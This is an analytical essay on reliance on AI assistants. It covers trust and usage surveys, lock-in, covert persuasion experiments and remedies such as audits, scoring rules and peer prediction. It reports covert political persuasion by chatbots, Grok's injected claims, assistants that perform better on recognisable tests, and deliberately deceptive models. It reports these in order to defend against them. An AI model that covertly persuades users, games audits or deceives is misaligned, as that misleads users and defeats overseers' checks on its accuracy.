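Reliance on assistants is particularly low for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes by August, up from 9% in 2025, but only 1% preferred them to other ways of getting news. The Reuters Institute's international survey found that 10% of people used chatbots for news every week and 1% called AI their main source.

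Use for health is higher. In June, KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 29% of American adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. In its March poll, it found that 32% had used AI for this purpose in the past year, fewer than had asked a doctor or another health care provider.

AI search summaries reach many more people because nobody has to choose them. In August, 77% of American adults saw them at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). The newsletter Plainspoke (2026) reports from the same survey that 59% saw them often, up from 45% a year before. Among people who had seen them, 58% trusted the information at least "some", up from 53%.

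Exposure to summaries has therefore grown faster than trust in them. Trust and use are more closely linked when people get news from chatbots, because they have to choose to open one. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People also used chatbots more in countries where trust in them was higher. This link was much weaker for social media, where people come across news without looking for it. The survey can't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use.

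People also use assistants whose mistakes they notice. Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. According to Plainspoke's account of the survey, only 29% of these users find it easy to tell what is true. They may mistake correct answers for errors or miss real errors.

### Dependence on one company

Market figures are the best evidence against lock-in to one company. In February 2025, ChatGPT received 76.5% of visits to the websites of the seven largest chatbots that Momentic tracks, based on estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. By October 2026, its share had fallen to 56.6%, while Gemini's had risen from 5.6% to 24.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to 11.7%.

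Other measures of ChatGPT's share differ widely but also show a decline. Fortune (2026) reports that its share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in about a year. According to TechRadar, ChatGPT accounted for 76.85% of the visits that chatbots sent to other websites in April 2026, but this was its lowest share on record.

ChatGPT's share of visits fell mainly because its rivals grew. It had only 2% fewer web visits in October 2026 than a year earlier, while visits to all seven chatbots together grew by 27%. Many of its existing users may have stayed or added a second assistant.

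A small survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), offers more direct evidence of switching. Of the 170 active users surveyed, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. But the researchers recruited mainly through online technology communities, whose members probably try new assistants more readily than most people.

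The same survey offers weak evidence that users become attached to their first assistant. ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had switched from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit and first impressions, but people who had already left one assistant may also have been harder to please.

Brand could strengthen people's attachment to an AI assistant. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 29% of people trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Gemini.

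Default placement seems to bring in visitors more reliably than it keeps them. Visits to Microsoft's Copilot website in the United States roughly doubled in spring 2026, but about two-thirds ended after a single page. By October, visits had returned to their earlier level. Momentic suspects that another Microsoft product had been sending people there. Gemini's share has also fallen since June, although Google includes it in Android phones and office software. However, website figures exclude most use inside such products, where defaults should matter most.

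An assistant's memory of its users may keep them with it for some purposes and not others. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) checked important information by asking several assistants, but stayed with Gemini for hobbies: "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds". Users can also transfer some of what one assistant knows about them to another. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment that required thousands of people to use a new chatbot, those who already used AI were asked to have their usual assistant write a document about their preferences, which the new chatbot could use. Participants' average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 within four weeks, though they were paid to use it. *Memory Power Asymmetry* predicts that a right to transfer such data would weaken lock-in.

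### Dependence on assistants as a class

Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude still relies on an AI assistant, so this switching doesn't show that people could go back to other sources. At present most people could, since half of American adults don't use chatbots, and those who use them for news usually have another main source.

Alternatives to AI assistants could weaken before many people feel the need for them. Google's AI summaries already reduce clicks to other websites, many of which depend on visitors for revenue. If a medical website closed for lack of readers, people who later came to distrust AI health advice would have one fewer source to turn to. People's own skills could decline too, though the evidence on doctors who use AI is disputed. Institutions might recover more slowly than individuals, since an office that no longer trains researchers would need years to replace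 them.

Depending on a class of sources can be reasonable. People depend on printed books and electricity, and few would be better off without them. If assistants are more accurate than the sources they replace, then by the Bayesian benchmark, people should rely on them. The danger is that the assistants may share an error, or that a better source may appear after people have lost the means to recognize it.

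Several people in *One Is Not Enough* checked one assistant's answer by asking another. This doesn't catch mistakes that both assistants learned from the same web pages.

### Where errors stay hidden

The risk of each kind of lock-in depends on what people ask. Code usually runs or fails within seconds. A programmer who ran 20 pieces of code a day could test 680 from each of two assistants in about three months of working days, and would notice a large difference between them within a week. But some errors stay hidden, such as a security flaw in a program that otherwise works.

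People often get almost no feedback on whether health advice was good. A patient with a cold recovers whether the advice was good or bad. Someone who takes a drug to prevent a stroke and never has one can't know whether the drug made the difference. Policies may take decades to have their full effect, and economists still disagree afterwards about what the policies caused. No future event will test an explanation of why an empire fell, so a reader can only compare it with other accounts, which may share its errors.

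On questions whose answers are hard to check, an assistant could remain worse than other sources for years without its users finding out, especially if they have come to trust it because of its record on something easier to check, such as code.

Public benchmarks help because one organisation can do the checking for everyone. A benchmark can put 680 questions to every leading assistant in one run and publish the scores. Experts can also grade medical answers that patients could never verify themselves. But a benchmark needs agreed answers, so it helps least on disputed history and policy. Well-known benchmarks can also fall out of use. Momentic notes that no flagship model released in September or October 2026 came with published scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, or SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test.

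Users must then act on the scores. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, even though the models' benchmark scores differed widely. Respondents may not have noticed these differences, or may have cared more about other things, such as the interface.

Improving accuracy is another reason for optimism. If the dominant assistant is right 98% of the time, even a perfect rival would correct only one answer in fifty, so people would lose little by staying. This argument is strong for questions with known answers, but weaker where nobody can measure accuracy, because people can't be sure that it has improved.

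### Whether an assistant could change its users' views

A source can also become less accurate after people have learned to trust it. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because it was so clumsy, but a company could tell its assistant to favour a view more subtly.

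Laboratory experiments suggest that this could be effective. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with championship debaters and professional canvassers in conversations with thousands of people. The AI was more persuasive, even when the human experts chose the subject and prepared in advance. AI may also be persuasive when its claims are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise or lower belief substantially, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy ended up trusting AI more than those who heard the case against it.

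Those people were in conversations designed to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. After four weeks with the new chatbot, 3,160 registered voters used it for another eight. For some, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others had a normal chatbot throughout, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

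Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved a broad measure of opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations and 21 points. The covert effect on the broad measure was statistically significant, but the 1-point change in support for the payment could be due to chance.

The chatbot had few chances to argue for basic income. It mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics. When it did mention basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more chances to raise the subject saw the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations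 offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, but they didn't trust it measurably less or send it noticeably fewer messages. Even mild dislike could make some people leave if the market had several good assistants, but a user who depended on one assistant might keep using it anyway.

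*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside experiments. AI has had few opportunities to influence people's political views, since only 8% of American adults had asked chatbots about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

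The experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence against the idea that a company could lead people to a single set of views by slipping its opinions into unrelated conversations. But the experiment lasted only eight weeks, and the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources.

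When a user asks about something the assistant is wrong about, the assistant doesn't need an opening to bring it up. Velez and colleagues came closer to this situation in a second test. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a more positive view to some and a balanced view to others. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.10 standard deviations.

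## Ways to keep trust tied to verified accuracy

If an assistant's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, its users can protect themselves only if someone notices the drop. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather. Checking medical advice takes an expert's time, so someone has to decide which answers are worth checking. For some questions, the correct answer never becomes known, and the only option is to compare what different people and sources report.

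### Scoring every source

Suppose a user has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and ten sources of unknown accuracy. She sees every source's answer to each question, then learns which were right. Under an algorithm called Hedge, or multiplicative weights, she gives each source a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by 0.87 whenever the source is wrong. For each new question, she picks a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its answer.

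In general, each answer has a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is right and 1 is wrong. A source with a total loss of *L* has a weight of exp(−η*L*), where η controls how fast the weights react. With *K* sources and *T* questions, the usual choice is η = √(8 ln *K* / *T*), as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) explains. Here η is 0.136, and exp(−0.136) is 0.87. The user's expected loss then exceeds that of the best single source by at most

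√(*T* ln *K* / 2) = √(1,000 × 2.30 / 2) ≈ 34

If the best source makes 100 errors, she can expect to make no more than about 134. This holds even if an enemy who knows her algorithm chooses which sources are wrong on each question, as long as he can't predict her random picks.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights, which starts at 10. When she is likely to follow a wrong source, the wrong sources must hold much of the weight, so the sum drops sharply. But it can never drop below the weight of the best source. Her expected loss therefore can't get far ahead of the best source's, and the excess is at most

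ln *K* / η + η*T* / 8

The first term is large if she learns too slowly, and the second is large if she reacts too much to luck. With η = 0.136, both terms are about 17.

Increasing the number of sources from ten to 1,000 raises the limit only from 34 to 59. With ten sources and 100,000 questions, the limit is 339, or about one extra error in 300 questions. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, proved that for an even number of sources and a long run of questions, no fixed η gives a better guarantee. In their worst case, two groups of sources take turns being right for most of the run, and then one source pulls ahead.

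The guarantee compares her with the best single source over the whole period, which is a low standard if sources change. Suppose one source is right on the first 500 questions and wrong on the next 500, another does the reverse, and the others are no better. The best single source makes 500 errors, so the guarantee allows her 534. She would follow the first source almost to the end, because it keeps its lead until it has made 500 errors. If she reset the weights every 100 questions, she could expect at most about 107 errors, because the guarantee would then compare her, in each block, with a source that made none.

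### Learning only about the source you ask

Most people see an answer only from the source they consult. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts an investor, who can look up how every stock did, with a doctor, who sees only how a patient responded to the treatment the doctor chose.

An algorithm called EXP3 adapts Hedge to the doctor's position. If the user had a one in ten chance of picking a source and it turned out to be wrong, she counts the error as ten errors. On average this gives the right total, because she sees only a tenth of the errors, but the estimates are much noisier. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, give the guarantee as

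√(2*TK* ln *K*) = √(2 × 1,000 × 10 × 2.30) ≈ 215

That is more than six times the figure for Hedge. She would need 40 times as many questions to bring the guaranteed excess down to the same share of the total.

EXP3 explores because it picks at random. Another algorithm, UCB1, explores by favoring sources that have been asked few questions. It adds a bonus to each source's share of correct answers, and the user asks the source with the highest total. The bonus is √(3 ln *t* / 2*n*), where *t* is the number of questions so far and *n* is the number that went to that source.

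Suppose she has asked her usual source 980 questions, of which it got 80% right, and a rival 20 questions, of which it got 60% right. With the bonus added, the usual source's total is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 and the rival's is 0.60 + 0.72 = 1.32, so she asks the rival. If the rival kept getting 60% right, she would return to her usual source after seeing a little over 110 of the rival's answers in total. A neglected source's bonus keeps growing, so she avoids the hot stove effect, in which people permanently drop a source after a bad start.

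Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, modelled a learner who can study either the result of her own choice or the result an expert got, without seeing what the expert chose. They recommend studying whichever result is expected to give her more information about the best choice. They also consider experts who may be incompetent or compromised. It can be worth testing such experts before relying on them.

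An organisation can explore without losing much accuracy. If a hospital sent 5% of its questions to services that were 10 points less accurate than its usual one, it would get one extra wrong answer in every 200 questions. It could also put every question to all the services and compare their answers afterwards, which would restore the stronger guarantee of Hedge. This would be very expensive with human specialists, but it is cheap with AI assistants.

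### Scoring probabilities

Many sources give probabilities instead of plain answers, and a careless way of scoring them can reward exaggeration. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. The Brier score, for example, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain faces these penalties:

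| Her forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

An honest forecast gives her the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for an honest forecast and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Brier penalties lie between 0 and 1, so a user can put them into Hedge without rescaling.

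A proper scoring rule still works if nobody will ever check most of the forecasts. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of asking people whether each of ten published findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. They have reason to be honest about all ten even if researchers will repeat only one, provided they can't tell which. The rule fails if the event being forecast would prevent payment. If a firm pays a forecaster at the end of the quarter to estimate its chance of bankruptcy, she does best to say zero, because she will collect her fee only if the firm survives.

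### Random audits

When answers are costly to check, an auditor can check a random sample for everyone. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 2% of them wrong. An auditor who checks 500 will find about 10 errors and can estimate the error rate to within

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The precision depends on the number of answers checked and hardly at all on the share, so 500 checks would do just as well for a service that gave ten million answers. If each check took 15 minutes, the audit would take 125 hours. No ordinary user could spare that, but it is a trivial cost when spread over a million users.

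Audits are poor at finding rare but dangerous errors. If one answer in 5,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 has less than a 10% chance of including one, and an auditor would need about 15,000 answers for a 95% chance. Auditors therefore have reason to sample more heavily where mistakes do the most harm, such as questions about drug doses.

The auditor's own mistakes matter more as sources improve. If she wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as errors, a source with a 2% error rate will appear to have a rate of about 3%. If she checks answers against references that copied from the source, she will miss the errors they copied.

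It also matters who pays the auditor. The developer has the records and the expertise, but an auditor it can replace has a reason to be lenient. If a rival paid instead, it would have a reason to want harsh findings. Large customers such as hospitals and law firms want the truth more than either does, and they could share the cost, though they will mostly care about their own kinds of question. A public agency could cover the other questions if it could hire people able to judge the answers.

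A source may also do better on audited questions than on others. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. If an assistant is right 98% of the time on questions it can recognise as a test and 90% of the time otherwise, an audit that uses recognisable questions will show 98%. A bigger audit of this kind will only make people more confident in a figure that is too high for ordinary use. A gap like this can arise without any intent to cheat, for example if a developer trains a model on questions like those in a well-known benchmark.

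The best defence is to draw the sample from answers the source has already given to real users, since it's too late for the source to take special care over them. But the auditor then needs access to users' conversations, with names removed, and a complete record that the developer can't edit after learning which answers the auditor has picked.

Audits can also give people a reason to take care. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, considered students who grade each other's essays. Say that careful grading takes effort that a student values at $1, and that a careful grade matches a teaching assistant's 90% of the time, while a careless one matches 50% of the time. If an assistant checks the essay and pays a $10 bonus for matching, careful grading earns the student an average of $10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = $4 more than careless grading.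 The effort is then worthwhile if the chance of a check is above 25%. A $50 bonus would lower that threshold to 5%. Gao and colleagues report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

### Peer prediction

If nobody can check the answers, one can still compare different people's answers with each other. But simply paying people to agree works badly. Lehmann describes a player who labels a picture of an Iberian lynx and wins a prize if a stranger gives the same label. She knows the exact species, but she is more likely to win if she just writes "lynx".

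Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict what others say. One version scores two people by how often they agree on the same question, minus how often one person's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. Suppose half of the true answers are yes, and two people each answer correctly 80% of the time, independently. Their answers match 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions, so each scores 0.18. Someone who guesses or always says yes scores zero, because her answers match her partner's equally often in both comparisons.

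If both of them instead copy their answers from the same assistant, their answers to the same question always match and their answers to different questions match half the time, so each scores 0.50. Copying nearly triples their scores, whether or not the assistant is right.

Gao and colleagues proved that the problem is general. No scheme that relies only on people's reports can guarantee that honest work always pays best, because people can often coordinate on something easy to see, such as an essay's length. They also found that combining peer prediction with a teaching assistant's checks requires more checks than the simple bonus for matching the assistant. Students whose essays nobody checks earn money by agreeing with each other, and the checks have to outweigh that incentive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls this potentially a very strong critique of peer prediction, because such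 easy signals exist in many real settings.

A partial fix is possible if one knows which assistant people are copying. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, put the same questions to a language model and compared people's answers only across questions to which the model gave the same answer. Copiers then agree as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score zero. In the example above, if the model is also right 80% of the time, two independent people would each score about 0.12.

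This is a practical problem for companies that pay people online to label data. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which up to 40% of such workers used language models for a summarising task. On two sets of real labels, their method could identify workers who copied some or all of their answers. But it couldn't fully remove the similarity between different answers from the same model, so catching cleverer cheats might require checking many answers against the truth. The method also measures only what people add to the model, so a worker who copies a perfectly accurate assistant scores zero.

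### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person two questions, namely what she thinks and how many others she expects to say the same. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 40% of engineers say a bridge is unsafe, but on average they expected only 25% to say so. "Unsafe" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. "Safe" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, although it is the majority view. People also earn points for accurately predicting what share will give each answer.

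The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An engineer who has seen cracks expects more of her colleagues to have seen them than an engineer who hasn't would expect. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share her view, which gives her a reason to state it.

Copying breaks this method too. Suppose 90% of people repeat an assistant's answer but expect only 70% to agree, because they underestimate how many others copy it. The assistant's answer is then surprisingly common and scores ln(0.90/0.70) = 0.25. The few people who looked into the question themselves and reached a different answer score ln(0.10/0.30) = −1.10. If everyone copies and everyone knows it, all the scores are zero, so they contain no information.

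The evidence for these methods is thin even where people don't copy. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are too complicated to explain to participants, so researchers often tell people only that honest answers will earn them the most. That statement alone seems to make answers more honest. In one experiment, people who didn't have to pay said they would give away 77% of their earnings, while people who did have to pay gave 44%. A third group, told that honesty would maximise their reward, said 47%.

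When players can see how a peer prediction scheme pays, they may learn to exploit it. In an experiment with a very simple version, players soon settled on false reports that paid more than honest ones, and those paid a flat fee were more honest. But honesty took no effort in that game, which favoured the flat fee.

The most promising result came from scoring forecasts against a trustworthy reference. Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make forecasts and rewarded some of them for predicting what a team of proven forecasters would say. According to Lehmann, this group was more accurate than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy, and about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes.

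Researchers have also begun to use peer prediction on AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had a small model predict one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The more the second answer improved the prediction, the higher it scored. They trained a model to deceive, then retrained it with these scores. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the predicting model was about 60 times smaller. When small models graded the answers directly, they did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

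In the retraining experiment, however, only one of the four models supplying answers had instructions to deceive. The theory also covers only a single liar among honest models, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem. Models that learned the same falsehood from the same web pages would predict each other's answers very well without colluding.

### Crediting each original source once

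Provenance records can show which answers are copies, and they would have exposed the toaster hoax. Suppose ten web pages agree on a claim, and each would be right 80% of the time if it had done its own research. Ten independent pages would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the records show that eight of them took the claim from one article, there are only three independent sources, and the odds rise by a factor of 64.

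For photographs and videos, the C2PA standard lets cameras and editing software attach a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Written claims are harder to trace, because people reword what they read and an assistant may draw on thousands of documents without tracking which ones. Two pages may therefore share a source even if no record links them. A complete record would show how many times someone has vouched for a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

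Records of where text came from would be most useful to AI developers, who could use them to exclude their own models' output from the references they test new models against. Local aggregators could also help by preserving separate bodies of knowledge for comparison.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. The system, called Community Notes, publishes a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a method known as bridging.

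Suppose 90% of left-wing raters and 10% of right-wing raters like one note, while 60% of each group like another. If three-quarters of the raters are left-wing, the first note wins a simple vote by 70% to 60%. A bridging algorithm favours the second, because it estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater and the note leaning the same way politically, and counts only the remaining support.

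In the company's randomised tests during the pilot, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). But a note takes time to collect ratings from both sides. The same review cites a study of 2.2 million posts in which notes took 24 hours on average to appear, while 99.3% of misleading posts had a reply disputing them within two hours. If 80% of a post's shares happen before the note appears, and the note cuts the rest by 30%, total shares fall by only 6%. The delay may explain why an analysis after the full launch, reported in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts.

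The notes don't seem to reduce how often corrected users post misleading content. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that these users' later posts drew fewer replies, mainly in the first week, but they kept posting much as before.

Bridging addresses cases where two camps have opposite biases and each trusts its own side's sources. It does not correct a bias that both camps share, so a false note that fits the shared bias would pass easily. It also assumes that the two sides reach their views independently. If left-wing and right-wing raters all asked the same assistant whether a note was accurate, their agreement would only reflect the assistant's answer.

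### Changing how people see answers

Developers can also change what happens when a person accepts an answer. Showing the correct answer promptly is the best-supported change, since participants in Jones and colleagues' study responded reliably to an AI adviser's record only when they got this feedback. But feedback aligns trust only with past accuracy. It did not protect many of the students in the study from a trusted adviser's first mistake, so users also need a way to spot new errors.

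An assistant that states its uncertainty accurately can help users decide which answers to check. Suppose it answers 100 questions and is correct to say it is 95% sure of 80 answers and 60% sure of the other 20. It will make about 12 errors, 8 of them among the 20 doubtful answers. A user who checked only those 20 would find about two-thirds of the errors with a fifth of the work. If the assistant said it was 95% sure of everything, she couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence, but their participants found out the right answer every time. Developers could reduce the overconfidence itself by training models with a proper scoring rule.

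A second opinion can also show a user which answers to check. If two assistants are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18 questions in 100. A user who looks up those 18 would find nine of the first assistant's ten errors. If the assistants share half of their errors, they will disagree on only ten questions, and the user would find five. A human expert or an older reference book may therefore be a better second opinion than another chatbot, even if it is less accurate overall.

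Some designers want people to make an effort before they accept an answer. Jones and colleagues had participants write down their own answer first, and Anthropic had testers approve each step, but both groups still let errors through. Neither study compared people with and without the requirement, so the requirement may still have helped.

### AI agents that learn which peers to trust

AI agents now often work in groups, and they too have to decide whom to believe. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a question, other agents' answers, and a record of what those agents had said in five earlier rounds. The record didn't include the correct answers, so the agent had to judge its peers' past work for itself.

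The first tests used two peers, one always right and one always wrong. Ordinary training, which rewarded the agent for correct final answers, raised its accuracy but taught it little about trust. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles at the last moment, so that the reliable one was wrong, one small model's score on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it had been judging the peers' arguments and ignoring their track records. When both peers were wrong, its score fell to 48.7%.

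Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The agent first saw only the record and wrote a profile of each peer. It then saw the new question, the peers' answers and its profiles, but not the record. The researchers also rewarded it for naming the reliable peer. With these changes, the same model got every maths problem right.

Further tests gave larger models four peers, three of which gave wrong answers with convincing arguments. On general knowledge questions where the agents saw only the peers' final answers, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% without the records and 97.8% with profiles. When the peers were ordinary models trying to answer correctly, the gain was much smaller, from 82.2% to 85.6%, or three questions out of 90. One likely reason is that the strongest peer was also Gemini 3 Flash, so its answers gave the agent little new information.

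After this improvement, Gemini 3 Flash trusted the peer with the good record, so its accuracy fell by more than 40% when the researchers swapped the peers' roles again. Jones and colleagues' students had the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a once-reliable peer may fail or be taken over by someone else, and they leave changes in reliability to future work. The training also required verified answers, because the researchers had to know which peer was reliable to reward the agent for naming it.

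### Choosing between the remedies

Each remedy deals with a different failure, and the person who would benefit is often not the one who would have to act:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring every source | Staying with a source that is no longer the best | Collecting every source's answers | Employers, or services that compare sources |
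| Deliberate exploration | Dropping a good source early or never trying it | Some worse answers now | Users and employers |
| Random audits | Errors that users don't notice | Experts' time and access to records | Developers and independent auditors |
| Peer prediction and truth serum | Careless or dishonest reports that nobody can check | Complexity, and the risk of copying | Whoever collects the reports |
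| Provenance records | Counting copies as separate evidence | Record-keeping at every step | Publishers and AI developers |
| Bridging | Trusting only one's own side | Volunteers' time and slow corrections | Social networks |
| Interface changes | Accepting answers without thought | Users' time and patience | Developers and employers |

Random audits look like the best place to start. They need no cooperation from users, they work even if everyone relies on the same source, and a few hundred checks are enough to reveal a serious decline. If auditors tested rival assistants in the same way and published the results, users would have less need to try the rivals themselves. Publishing would also let people see checking being done, and in Biswas's simulations, people checked far more when they could see others doing it.

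A dominant developer has little to gain from an audit that might favour a rival, so it may refuse. Large customers can make access to the records needed for an audit a condition of buying. A health service that pays for millions of answers a year has much more leverage than any patient, but only while it can switch to another supplier.

Audits are weakest on questions with no agreed answer, but an auditor can still check parts of the answer. If the question is why an empire fell, for example, she can find out whether the battles happened on the dates given and whether the historians quoted wrote those words.
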